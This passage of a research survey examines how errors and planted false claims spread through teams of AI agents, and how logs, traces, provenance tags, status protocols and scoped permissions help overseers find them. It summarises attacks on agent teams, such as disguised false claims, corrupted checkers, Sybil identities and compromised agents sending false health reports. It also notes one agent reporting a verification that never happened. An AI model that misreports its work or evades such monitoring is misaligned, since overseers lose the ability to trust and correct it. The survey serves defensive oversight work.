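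The model assumes a constant recovery rate δ, but agents evidently drop a claim less readily when their neighbours hold it. Banerjee and Moghaddas added agents that never gave up a claim, then removed them once the whole group believed it. The remaining agents went on believing it. So if the firm corrects only one agent, that agent may soon adopt the claim again. The model also has no recovery rate for files. In one run of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single document went on affecting new readers for 41 time steps.

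**Unchanging content.** AgentWorm spread less well when agents reworded it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* adds that it may matter more when agents leave an attack out than when they garble it. In a version where agents had to reproduce the attack from memory, affected agents left it out of 32% of their documents at the first handoff and about 65% at the second and third, though the later figures come from few documents. A constant β would therefore overstate how far such an attack spreads. But agents have little reason to reword or leave out an account number, because it is short and the task requires it.

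**The formula assumes that agents fail separately.** Suppose instead that one false claim in twenty convinces every agent at the firm, because they all run on the same model, and the other nineteen convince none. The average β is 0.05, so the formula predicts that claims die out in the tree, but the one convincing claim reaches all 31 agents within four rounds. Real agents are less alike than this, but the more they share, the less we can learn about the worst case from an average rate.

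### What an operator could estimate from logs

The interaction graph is the easiest part of the model to estimate, because logs of messages and file reads show which agents' output entered each agent's context. The graph's spectral radius can then be calculated with a standard method. If agents shared a file that wasn't logged, the calculated radius would be too low.

To estimate β, an operator can trace a known error through past records, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* does, and count how often an unaffected agent received something containing the error and how often it then relied on it. In that study, agents met affected documents in only 18% to 55% of their readings but adopted the claim in 69% to 100% of those cases, so limited exposure restricted the spread more than caution did. The operator should count messages from above and from below separately, since averages hide the difference between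 them.

Recovery is harder to observe. An agent that stops mentioning a claim may have dropped it or may have had no reason to repeat it. To find out, the operator has to give the agent a task that depends on the claim. Wu and colleagues think their tests could not measure contact rates, recovery rates or the reproduction number, and they call for experiments on whole systems with detailed recording.

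Small samples also make the ratio hard to estimate. If the firm finds that agents adopted an error in 5 of 100 exposures, the true β could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%. Even if the firm knows that δ is exactly 0.2, the ratio for the tree could then be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.8, so the firm can't tell whether it is above or below the threshold.

Rates measured on ordinary mistakes also probably underestimate the rates for an attack, because an attacker can choose what to plant. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim without disguise, it usually failed to reach the team's final product, and the highest success rate for any combination of package and task was 47%. When they presented the claim so that it fitted the team's work, it succeeded at least 76% of the time in five of the six packages.

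## What experiments show about team size and layout

The epidemic model suggests that a failure spreads further as agents gain links, unless they use those links to correct one another. Researchers can test this by adding agents to a team or by rearranging a fixed number of agents. They have done both, but mostly with teams much smaller than the 31-agent firm, and often without planting a fault.

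Kim and colleagues compared four ways of organising a team on finance, planning, web-browsing, office and software tasks, and studied the mistakes that arose naturally. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) had four agents judge invented loan applications, either in sequence or in parallel. Other researchers caused problems deliberately. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026) gave some agents a misleading passage to read, and Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (*TAMAS*, 2025) attacked teams of four in six different ways.

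| Study | Agents | Models | What varied | Fault introduced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Up to 4, with one test up to 9 | Nine from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Separate agents, a coordinator, peers, or a coordinator plus peers | None | Separate agents failed 63% of tasks, the other teams 52% to 55%, a single agent 53% |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 4, plus a judge in the parallel version | Llama, Mistral and Qwen | Order of a chain; chain or parallel vote | None | Order alone moved approval rates by 14 points or more |
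| Becker and colleagues | 3 | Three open-weight models | Debate or independent votes | A misleading passage for one agent | Debate did no better than a majority vote |
| Kavathekar and colleagues | 4 | Ten | Coordinator, fixed turns, or free handoffs | Six kinds of attack | Teams were highly vulnerable |
| *From Local Errors to System Failures* | 6 roles | Three Qwen models | Six workflows | An error shown to one agent or to all that read the task | Accuracy fell 2 to 4 points with one agent exposed, 16 to 27 with all |
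| *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* | 6, with one test from 3 to 12 | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max | Ring, full mesh or hubs; team size | False claims from one or two agents, or a corrupted checker | Fewest false claims in the ring, most with hubs |
| Anthropic | 10 to 80 | Five Claude models | Team size and instructions | None | The share of merged work fell with size, steeply for two older models |

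These studies count different things, including failed tasks, loan approvals, false claims and merged code. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) separates actions an agent only proposes from those it carries out. Of the studies in the table, only TAMAS counts harmful actions that agents carry out, and its tools are simulated.

It is also hard to change a layout without changing something else. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that a new layout often brings different shared memory, permissions or oversight. In TAMAS, for example, the coordinator also writes a plan and keeps a record of progress, while teams that take fixed turns have neither. If the two kinds of team respond differently to an attack, the plan could be the reason.

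Two earlier studies, *NetSafe* (2025) and Huang and colleagues' 2025 work on the resilience of collaborating agents, also tested teams with faulty or attacked agents. Niu and colleagues cite *NetSafe* as evidence that a team's layout and connectivity affect how vulnerable it is to several attacks.

### Adding agents and links

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (June 2026) varied layout and team size with a fault present. Six agents, two on each of three models, answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. From the second round on, each agent read its neighbours' last answers before writing its own. An automatic checker split the answers into single claims and marked those that were both incorrect and unsupported as hallucinations. The faults were attacks that planted false claims in one or two agents, or biased a checker towards accepting such claims.

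When agents were under attack and had no defence, hallucinations made up 9.1% of claims in a ring, 12.6% in a full mesh, and 13.9% in a layout where a few hubs had most of the links. In the size test, the rate rose from 9.4% with three agents to 11.8% with six, 13.9% with nine and 15.7% with twelve. It also rose with longer discussions, from 8.2% after one round to 16.1% after ten.

A single agent had a rate of 13.1%, slightly worse than the team of six but better than the teams of nine and twelve. This could mean that correction outweighs spread only in smaller teams. The comparison is loose, however, because a lone agent has no neighbours through which an attacker could reach it.

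The direction of these results fits the epidemic model, but some of the paper's figures conflict. The paper defines amplification as the hallucination rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first. For the attack through one agent, the round-by-round figures give 1.78, but the paper reports 1.28. It also gives two reproduction numbers for unattacked teams, 0.34 and 0.04. The ranking of the layouts is therefore more believable than the exact rates.

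Even the ranking has more than one possible explanation, and these cannot be separated in this experiment. An agent in a ring reads two answers per round, while an agent in a six-agent mesh reads five. The mesh may have done worse because its agents read more false claims, or because they had more text to read and handled it less well.

The number of attackers may matter as much as the layout. *Colosseum* (2026) had agents arrange meetings while several adversaries repeated the same false claim about one agent, such as that it was away all week. In most layouts, including a star and a full mesh, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries, but the overall schedule suffered less. When each adversary lied about a different agent, the false beliefs spread less but the schedule got worse. How widely a false claim spreads can therefore be a poor measure of the harm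 it does.

### Whether discussion corrects errors

Links are worth their risk only if agents use them to correct mistakes. Becker and colleagues tested this with more than 10,000 misleading passages written by language models. Reading a relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Teams that debated lost much less accuracy when only one of three agents had read the passage, which might suggest that the other two had persuaded it to correct its mistake.

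Debate was no more accurate than a majority vote among three independent answers, one of them from an agent that had read the misleading passage. The vote did as well because the misinformed agent was already outnumbered. A one-sentence warning that the material might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points when agents voted and up to 28 when they had to reach a consensus.

A majority can correct a mistake only if its members know something relevant. It would not protect the firm against the wrong account number, because only the purchasing worker could have checked that number against the letter.

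In a chain, a later agent can correct an earlier one, but Bajaj and colleagues found that their larger models almost never did. They gave four agents different roles, such as regulator and risk manager, and tried all 24 orders on 5,760 loan applications. Small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Models with 70 billion or more parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors, so the first agent in effect made the decision.

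Changing the order of the agents could move a small model's approval rate from 67% to above 95%. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager came first and highest when the data scientist did. The exact ranges are uncertain because the paper reports a range of 14 points for large models in one place and at least 21 in another. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones may not show the same near-total agreement.

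### Coordinators that filter and coordinators that broadcast

A coordinator receives reports from every agent below it, so it can stop an error before the others see it or pass the error to all of them. Kim and colleagues provide most of the evidence that coordinators filter errors. They report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for separate agents and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, but this measure is easy to misread.

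Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the text the agents produced, as a measure of the extra work caused by poor coordination, so they don't mean that separate agents made 17 times as many errors. Their direct measure compares the share of tasks that a team and a single agent fail, and it gives a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, error amplification had no significant effect on performance. The separate agents never communicated, so no error could pass from one to another. Their disadvantage was that nobody checked their work before a program joined the answers.

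A coordinator reduced omissions much more than numerical errors. The rate of omitting a fact established earlier was 24.1% with separate agents and 8.3% with a coordinator, while the rate of numerical errors fell only from 23.2% to 18.3%. Agents that debated as peers did nearly as well on omissions, at 11.2%, and equally well on numbers. A coordinator can notice a missing fact by comparing several reports, but it may have to redo a calculation to find a wrong figure. The firm's coordinator could notice that a payment request had no account number, but it cannot tell that the number is wrong.

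Adding links between peers to a team that already had a coordinator did not help. These mixed teams had the highest rate of numerical errors, 26.4%, because rounding mistakes spread between agents. Misunderstandings and conflicts over tasks also rose, from 1.8% with a coordinator alone to 12.4%.

How well a coordinator filters errors depends on the model it runs on. In the parallel version of the loan experiment, four agents decided independently and a judge combined their verdicts, which removed the effect of order. But when the judge ran on a model with 3 billion parameters, it approved about 98% of applicants, including 95% of those with poor credit. A judge with 70 billion parameters approved 75% of applicants with poor credit and 90% of those with good credit. Bajaj and colleagues argue that safety depends on layout, not model size, but this result shows that it depends on both.

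None of these coordinators was compromised. When the fault starts at the centre, the evidence suggests that central coordination makes things worse. The false notice that Xie and colleagues gave to a manager reached its whole team, and the layout with hubs did worst in the hallucination study. The two sets of results are compatible because a sound coordinator with the means to check can filter errors from below, while a faulty one reaches everyone directly. For the firm, concentrating work in one coordinator makes sense only if something else can check that coordinator.

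### Predicting a team's errors from its agents

Testing every possible layout would take too long, so it would help to measure each agent once and calculate what the team will do. *From Local Errors to System Failures* attempts this in four steps:

1. The researchers run a team twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error, and keep everything else the same.
2. A separate model, the observer, compares the two runs. For each agent, it scores how much the input changed and how much the output changed, from 0 to 1. It uses four scales: factual error, hallucination, faithfulness to the source, and irrelevance to the task.
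3. From many such pairs, the researchers fit two tables of numbers for each agent. The first, *A*, describes how changes in the messages it receives combine to change its input. The second, *M*, describes how a change in its input alters its output.
4. To predict the effect of a new error, they start where it enters and work through the agents in order, using output change = *M* × *A* × changes received. Each predicted output becomes part of the next agent's input.

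Suppose there is only one scale and each of the firm's agents passes on 90% of any change. An error in what the purchasing lead receives passes through the lead, the coordinator, the payments lead and the payments worker, leaving 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the change. If the claim also reached the payments worker by a second route, the method would add that contribution. When agents exchange several rounds of messages, each turn counts as a separate step, so every route has an end. The method therefore also works for one-way chains, where the spread threshold is not useful.

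The researchers tested six workflows, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a mesh, mainly on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The predictions ranked the test conditions well by how much the final output would change, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 for the three models, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A simpler method that related the planted error directly to the final output, ignoring the agents in between, scored 0.36 to 0.58.

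The method predicted the size of the change much less accurately, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, hardly better than the simpler method's 0.25 or 0.26. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation averaged 0.81, but the typical error in size ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. The method ranked the conditions well for questions about both DNA and photosynthesis, yet its typical error in size was 0.02 for DNA and 0.39 for photosynthesis. An operator could use such predictions to decide which weak point to repair first, but not to estimate how much damage an error would do.

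The scores for the main predictions are also open to question because the observer that produced them received information about the planted error, although it was instructed not to treat that information as evidence. The researchers later checked the observer against judgements by GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found good agreement on factual errors, but that check used a different scoring procedure.

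A further limit, which matters more for choosing a layout, is that the researchers fitted the two tables separately for each workflow. Their results show that measurements made in one layout predict the effect of other errors in that layout, but not that the firm could use measurements from its present tree to predict what would happen in a mesh.

The effect of an error also depended on where it entered. When every agent that read the task saw the same false information, average accuracy over the six workflows fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model. When only one agent saw it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Layout mattered as well. With the same model in both layouts and the error in the shared input, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with rounds of feedback. At the firm, a false entry in the shared folder would be more like an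 error in the shared input than an error seen by one agent.

A related calculation tries to locate a failing agent by subtracting the part of each agent's decline that is attributable to the agents before it. It correctly identified a disabled agent in 77% of tests, compared with 43% for a method that measured only how much each agent's own work had changed. In a separate test, restoring the original instructions of one agent chosen this way raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to a healthy team's 32%. But a disabled agent produced only a placeholder instead of its work, which is far easier to notice than a plausible false claim.

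### Teams of 10 to 80 agents

In the largest controlled comparison of team sizes, Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based fantasy game. The experiment included no planted fault. Each team worked for 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and they all shared a forum and a store of code. Agents added work to the game by opening pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code that take effect only when merged.

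Teams merged a smaller share of their pull requests as they grew, and the drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, teams on these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. Teams on the newer models, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, closed most of what they opened even at that size.

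Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview managed this mostly by avoiding collaboration. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so there was little to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5 had a high merged share while also doing substantial work on files that other agents had also written. The games were poor in every case.

Anthropic also tried giving agents set roles or naming one of them chief executive, and neither made much difference. Destefanis and Aste similarly found that naming a coordinator did not concentrate messages around it. Telling agents to follow a hierarchy is therefore a weak test of a hierarchical layout, because they can still contact anyone.

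The share of pull requests that are merged measures coordination, not resistance to a compromised agent, since an abandoned pull request may contain good code and a merged one may contain an error or an attack. Better coordination could even lower resistance, because a team that merges quickly and shares many files gives a malicious change more ways to reach other agents' work. A team that merges almost nothing would stop most malicious changes, along with most useful ones.

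In another experiment, Anthropic had 45 agents running on Mythos Preview search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, review one another's findings on a forum and submit them to a separate arbiter agent. They found 266 flaws and produced 27 million tokens. Agents working independently, with instructions to search only the core code, found 21 flaws and produced 6.5 million tokens. Within that code, the two methods found flaws at similar rates. The team's agents built tools and specialised, which shows that dozens of agents can work together usefully. But they did not build on one another's findings, so a mistake by one did little harm to the rest.

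### What small teams can show about dozens

Five of the seven studies in the table used fewer than ten agents throughout, the hallucination study used at most twelve, and only Anthropic's used dozens. Even *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which was designed to measure the effect of team size, tested only one to eight agents. Among larger tests with false claims or attacks, Banerjee and Moghaddas compared networks of 30 agents but used small, older models, and Microsoft attacked a platform of more than 100 agents but didn't vary its size or layout.

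Experiments with small teams can show that an effect exists, such as a coordinator catching omissions or agents in a chain following the first one. They are a poor basis for estimating how large the effect would be at the firm, partly because layouts differ less when there are few agents. With six agents, a full mesh has 15 links, two and a half times as many as a ring, which has 6. With 31 agents, the mesh has 465 links, fifteen times as many as the ring, which has 31.

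The length of a test also affects its results. In a six-agent ring, a false claim needs only three handoffs to reach every agent, so five rounds are enough. In a ring of 31, five handoffs in each direction would reach at most 11 agents, including the one where the claim started. A short test with six agents could therefore make a ring look almost as exposed as a mesh, even though the difference would be large with 31 agents.

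Extending a trend from small teams to larger ones is also risky. In the hallucination study, each addition of three agents raised the rate by less than the one before, first by 2.4 points, then 2.1, then 1.8. If the increases keep shrinking at that pace, the rate levels off at about 20% by 30 agents, but if the rate keeps rising at its average pace, it reaches 28%. The four measured team sizes can't show which projection is right, and Anthropic's results suggest that the answer may change with the next generation of models.

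The firm's tree also has a layer of team leads, which most of these teams lack. Every report at the firm passes through a lead before it reaches the coordinator, whereas the coordinator in the teams that Kim and colleagues tested dealt directly with the agents doing the work. A lead might catch an error before the coordinator sees it, or might drop the one remark that would have revealed the error. Tests of a single coordinator with three or four workers can't show which happens more often.

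## Recording what agents do, say and are allowed to do

The firm needs records of what its agents do to find out whether its own team leads catch errors or let them through. Someone investigating a loss needs the same records to learn which agents handled the job, what each one received and who authorised it.

### Four records of one order

Suppose the firm buys 200 boxes of paper for $4,800 under order number 5127. The supplier's letter gives a new bank account ending in 4471. The purchasing worker misreads the smudged last digit and records 4477. After the usual four handoffs, a payments worker sends the money to the wrong account.

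An execution log lists events in chronological order, with the agent's name, what it did and whether it succeeded. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to keep systems of agents running, gives a sample log for a customer's refund that passes through several agents. Every line includes the refund's number, so a reader can separate it from other work. The last line is an error from an agent whose request lacked a required field. A warning a third of a second earlier shows that the agent checking the refund policy caused the error by using the wrong field names, so someone who read only the last line would blame the wrong agent.

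Order 5127 would produce no such warning. The firm's log would show five agents finishing their work successfully. The only sign of trouble would be the difference between the two account numbers, which would be visible only if the log included the text of the letter and the worker's note.

A trace adds links between the steps. Each step has its own number and the number of its parent, the step that started it.

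| Step | Agent or tool | What happens | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Takes on order 5127 | None |
| 2 | Purchasing lead | Prepares the order | 1 |
| 3 | Purchasing worker | Notes the supplier's account as 4477 | 2 |
| 4 | Document tool | Opens the letter, which gives 4471 | 3 |
| 5 | Payments lead | Arranges the payment | 1 |
| 6 | Payments worker | Prepares the transfer | 5 |
| 7 | Banking tool | Sends $4,800 to account 4477 | 6 |

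An investigator who follows the parent links back from the bank transfer reaches the payments worker, the payments lead and then the coordinator, but not the letter, because the coordinator started the purchasing and payments work separately. Parent links record which step started another, but the account number passed up the purchasing branch to the coordinator and then down the payments branch. The investigator therefore also needs to know what each step received and returned. With that information, the investigator can find the number in the purchasing lead's report to the coordinator and trace it back to the letter.

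Rewording does not damage the parent links, because ordinary software attaches them without involving the model. But it can make a search for the content fail. If the purchasing lead had written only "pay to the supplier's new details, attached", a search of the messages for 4477 would have missed that handoff. The links can also be missing. In Microsoft's test with an intermediary, a timer activated each agent, so the second agent's request and the first agent's reply might have ended up in separate traces with no link between them.

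Software can combine many traces into an interaction graph by drawing an arrow for every handoff. Reid and colleagues recommend giving overseers such a view of how information flows. At the firm, it would reveal a purchasing worker that had begun writing directly to a payments worker, which the chart does not allow. Order 5127 would look normal, because its handoffs all followed the chart. An arrow also shows only that one agent's output reached another agent, and the second agent may have ignored it.

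The graph also needs arrows from the agent that wrote a file to the file, and from the file to each agent that read it. Without them, it would leave out a supplier list in the shared folder, or a message board like the one OpenAI's agents made.

The fourth record is a provenance tag, which stays with a file or an entry in it. The tag for the supplier's new account might list the purchasing worker, the time and the letter, and include a note that nobody had confirmed the number by phone. Reid and colleagues recommend distinguishing agent-generated material from verified material and telling agents to give the verified material more weight. In the AI Village, a tag would have shown that an agent had created the empty contact list without a source.

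A tag can be wrong, though. The firm's file software can reliably fill in the author and the time, but only the purchasing worker can report what evidence it used, and a compromised worker could cite a letter that never existed. The tag also doesn't carry over when an agent copies the number into a message. If the payments lead receives only "4477", it can't tell that the entry was unconfirmed.

### Accurate records of bad decisions

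A complete and truthful record may show nothing wrong even when an agent has made a mistake. Wang and colleagues give two invented examples. In the first, a patient asks an agent to move a medical appointment but to keep the old one until a new time is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Each call to the booking software succeeds, so a monitor looking for failed calls would find none. In the second, an expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. The trace shows the agent reading the receipt, classifying the expense, checking the policy and paying, as it normally would.

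The log is enough to detect the first mistake if someone has written a rule that a confirmation must come before a cancellation. Detecting the second requires judging what was on the receipt. Order 5127 is more like the second case, because every step happened in the right sequence and the mistake is in what one agent read.

Reid and colleagues suggest recording what each agent inferred from its input as well as the input itself. The purchasing worker might then have written that the last digit looked like a 7 but could be a 1, and the firm would have had a record of the doubt that the message left out. This depends on the worker noticing the doubt and reporting it honestly.

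Wang and colleagues propose that a firm running an open model on its own computers could also record some of the model's internal data, including the scores it uses to choose each piece of text. If 7 and 1 had scored almost equally, the record would show that the model was uncertain, even though the worker never mentioned it. But a model can be confidently wrong, so a much higher score for 7 would not show that the digit was right.

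The firm should also keep entries written by the software around an agent separate from the agent's own reports, and store the software's entries where agents cannot change them. The software can record that the agent called a tool, whereas the agent's summary is only text generated by the model. In Microsoft's test, one agent reported a verification that did not appear in its system's logs.

### A shared vocabulary for traces

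The firm's teams may use agents built with different software, which may record the same event under different names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common format for logs, traces and measurements. Its conventions for generative AI add standard names for what models and agents do, so one monitoring tool can read records from several products.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the spans (steps in a trace) for creating an agent, calling an agent and running a tool. The fields include the agent's ID, name and version, the conversation, the model, the amount of text processed and any error.

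Most of these fields are not required in every record. When one agent calls another, that document always requires only the type of operation and the company that provides the model. The record must include the agent's ID only where it applies, and it omits the messages unless someone chooses to include them. A record of the payments worker's step could therefore follow the conventions without containing the account number or showing which of the five payments workers acted.

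The conventions are also unfinished. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes to them in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. In June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository so that it could develop them on their own schedule, and a notice on the old page now directs readers there (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software company TrueFoundry, that on 21 August the new repository still had the status "Development" and had no official release. In mid-October, Gosmar and colleagues still described the conventions as experimental.

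The changes can cause an investigator to miss records. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and OpenTelemetry advises makers of existing products not to switch to newer versions by default. If the purchasing team's software uses the old name and the payments team's software uses the new one, a search for either name will find only one team's records of order 5127. The firm can avoid this by checking which version each product uses and converting the records to one format.

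A shared vocabulary still requires a way to collect the records. Many firms send their agents' calls to models and tools through a gateway, a single checkpoint that can record all of them. According to the article for TrueFoundry, which sells one, a gateway records only what passes through it. An agent's planning, the tools it runs on its own machine and any calls that go around the gateway need separate recording. Otherwise, the trace will look complete even though those steps are missing.

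Traces can also have gaps because, according to Gosmar and colleagues, software normally sends the record of a step only after the step ends. If the payments worker hangs halfway through the transfer, that step may not appear in the trace at all, just when the overseer most needs to see it.

### The price of keeping the text

The account number is in the text of the messages, so nobody could explain the loss on order 5127 from a trace without text. But text takes far more space than names and times, partly because a model usually receives the whole conversation again at each step. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions in an hour, each adding one message, and the log stores everything the model receives. The log stores one message at the first action, two at the second, and so on up to 40 at the last. That adds up to 820 stored messages, of which only 40 are distinct.

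If the agent never shortened its context, an eight-hour day of 320 actions would produce 51,360 copies of messages. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards avoids most of this duplication. Searching the records may be a bigger problem than storing them. OpenTelemetry used to record each message as a separate event but dropped that design because, according to Greptime, long conversations produced many small events that were hard to search and connect.

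Recording text also creates a privacy risk. The firm's staff-records team handles home addresses and medical notes, which only a few people are allowed to see. If a central log stores every message, anyone who can search the log can read these details, and so can an attacker who breaks into it. The conventions therefore let the operator decide whether to record text. Wang advises deciding beforehand where to record it, what to remove, how long to keep it and who may read it.

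The firm could keep the full text for purchasing and payments, and only names, times and links for staff records. That would explain the loss on order 5127 and protect the medical notes. But if a false claim started in the staff-records team, an investigator could see which agents had been in contact but not what they had told one another.

Reid and colleagues describe a method that reduces how much private data agents handle. Agents pass a placeholder, such as "this supplier's account", and trusted software fills in the real value at the end, after checking that the recipient is allowed to have it. The logs of the agents' messages therefore contain no account number. With this method, the agents relaying the request on order 5127 could not have changed the number, but the purchasing worker could still have put the wrong one in the supplier file. The firm would only have to check that file,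 and could require a phone call before any change to it.

### A draft standard for agents' current state

Logs and traces describe what agents did. An overseer also needs to know what state they are in now, for example whether a payments agent that has stopped responding has crashed or is waiting for approval. The Agent Status Protocol, which Gosmar and colleagues published as a draft on 16 October 2026, defines a way for agents to report their current state to a central status server. No standards body has reviewed or endorsed it. The draft leaves a reference implementation and a first small trial to future work, so there is no evidence yet of how well the protocol works.

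The draft divides an agent's state into five dimensions, which can change independently.

| Dimension | What it describes | The payments worker during order 5127 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Whether the agent is starting, idle, busy, paused or stopped | Busy |
| Health | Whether it can do its work, or has hit a limit or lost a tool | Healthy |
| Task | How far each of its tasks has got | Awaiting approval |
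| Floor | Whether it has the turn to speak in a group conversation | Not in one |
| Governance | Whether a guardrail or operator has restricted it | Normal |

With a single status such as "running", the overseer could not tell this worker from a stuck one. The five dimensions show that the worker is healthy and needs a person to approve the payment.

A crashed agent cannot report that it has crashed, so the draft uses heartbeats, which are short signals sent at regular intervals. Each agent chooses an interval between 1 and 300 seconds when it registers. If the server receives nothing for two and a half intervals, it marks the agent as unreachable. With a ten-second interval, the server waits 25 seconds, which allows for one lost signal and some delay. If all 31 agents used that interval, they would send 89,280 heartbeats in an eight-hour day, nine times the number of actions they take, though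 each heartbeat is small.

An agent can keep sending heartbeats after its work has stopped. The draft therefore has an optional progress counter, which goes up whenever the agent completes a step such as a model call or a tool call. If the counter does not rise for too long during active work, the server marks the agent as stalled. Tasks waiting for approval or for another agent are exempt from this check. The counter would miss an agent stuck repeating useless calls, since each call raises it. A separate, optional time limit on the task could catch that.

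Agents must report every change of state, and they number their reports because messages can arrive out of order. Suppose the payments worker sends report 17, reporting that it is working, and then sends report 18, reporting that it is waiting for approval, but report 18 arrives first. When report 17 arrives, the server adds it to the history and keeps "waiting for approval" as the current state. The numbers must increase but can skip values, so a jump from 18 to 20 does not prove that a report is missing.

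Gosmar and colleagues also deal with agents that report falsely. Other components can report on an agent, and the server records the source of each report. A guardrail (software that screens an agent's behaviour) can mark an agent as quarantined, and the agent cannot remove that mark by reporting that it is normal. An operator can override both the guardrail and the agent. Reports from fellow agents carry less weight than those from guardrails or operators. If several agents report that the payments worker is not answering, but the worker reports that it is healthy, the server shows both reports so that the overseer sees the contradiction.

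The draft counts software acting for a person, including a coordinator, as an operator. If the firm let its coordinator lift quarantines, an attacker who controlled the coordinator could clear the quarantine mark from other compromised agents. It would be safer to give that power to a person.

The override also works only after someone notices a problem. Until then, as Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge, a compromised agent can send well-formed heartbeats and false reports indefinitely. The protocol carries no message text, which protects private data but prevents it from revealing a wrong account number. While the money for order 5127 went to the wrong account, the status server would have shown healthy agents and completed tasks. Even these limited status data need protection, because an attacker could use them to learn which systems exist and when they fail.

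### Who acted, and for whom

The firm runs five payments workers on the same design, so a record that names only "a payments worker" is not much help in identifying which one acted. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent its own lasting ID, linked to a named person who is accountable for how the agent is set up and behaves. They also recommend that organisations manage agents through the same access system as employees and give each agent its own permissions.

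An ID is reliable only if its owner can prove the ID is theirs. One way to do so is with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can verify. If the purchasing lead's software signs its messages, an impostor without the key cannot forge them. But a signature does not show whether a message is true. A compromised lead can still send a false account number with a valid signature.

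Shared credentials keep an agent's ID out of other systems' records. If all five payments workers log in to the bank through one account, the bank's record of the $4,800 transfer shows only that account. The firm may be able to identify the worker by matching the time of the transfer to its own logs, but the match is uncertain if two workers paid similar amounts in the same minute. If the workers used the finance director's login instead, the bank's record would attribute the transfer to the finance director.

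A separate login for each agent is still not enough if the agent works for several people. A worker that handles requests from the office manager and the head of sales has one ID, so its log must also record which of them each task was for. Reid and colleagues think existing standards can solve these problems within an organisation.

The record should also show what the agent was allowed to do. For order 5127, the narrowing of authority that Reid and colleagues recommend could work as follows:

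1. The finance director allows the coordinator to arrange supplier payments of up to $10,000 each.
2. The coordinator allows the payments lead to pay for order 5127 only, up to $4,800.
3. The payments lead allows one worker to make a single payment to that supplier, today.
4. When the worker asks for the transfer, the payment software checks that all three permissions still apply.

An attacker who controlled the worker could then misuse one payment of $4,800, but not the coordinator's wider authority. An investigator could trace the permissions back to the finance director even if the messages were unclear.

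Step 4 is necessary because authority can change during a task. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent negotiating with suppliers' agents over several days. Its principal had mistakenly given it a limit of $20,000 and lowered it to $10,000 partway through. The agent had checked its limit only at the start, so it agreed to a price above the new limit. Checking again before the purchase would have prevented this.

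The check has to cover the request as well as the agent. In the earlier case of the invented refund, the payments worker had valid access, but the request was invalid.

None of this would have saved the $4,800, because the right people had authorised the order, the amount and the supplier. To prevent the loss, the worker's permission would also have had to name the bank account, with the number taken from a source independent of the purchasing worker's note.

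### One party behind many names

Even with signed IDs, one party can mislead others by controlling several identities, as with the three official-sounding agents in Microsoft's test. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. With an average of 88 agents per person, the number of agents that agree on something is weak evidence of how many people agree. The figure doesn't show how many of the agents were fakes, because people can have good reasons to run many agents.

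If each ID leads to a verified person, a system can count the 88 agents as one voice. That requires a check that stops people from registering twice, such as an official document or a phone number. Reid and colleagues note that such checks are hard to carry out on a large scale. They also require collecting personal data about everyone who runs an agent. The problem is much smaller inside the firm, because the firm creates all the accounts itself.

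### Where the trace stops

The firm can require these records only from agents it governs. Reid and colleagues divide systems into three tiers, according to the rules that any two agents share. Order 5127 could involve any of these tiers.

| Tier | Who sells the paper | Who can require records | Where the trace is likely to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One governing organisation | A person at the supplier, by letter | The firm | Wherever the firm's own recording has a gap |
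| A shared framework | The supplier's agent, in a marketplace that both companies have joined | Each company for its own agents, and the marketplace through its rules | At the company boundary, unless the rules join the two sets of records |
| An open environment | An unknown agent that found the firm online | The firm, for its own agents only | At the firm's last message out |

A firm can change tier without noticing. If the supplier starts using an agent to write letters and answer questions, the firm's agents are dealing with an agent the firm does not govern, even though the firm's own chart has not changed. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may wrongly place such systems in the first tier because they expect the other party to be a person.

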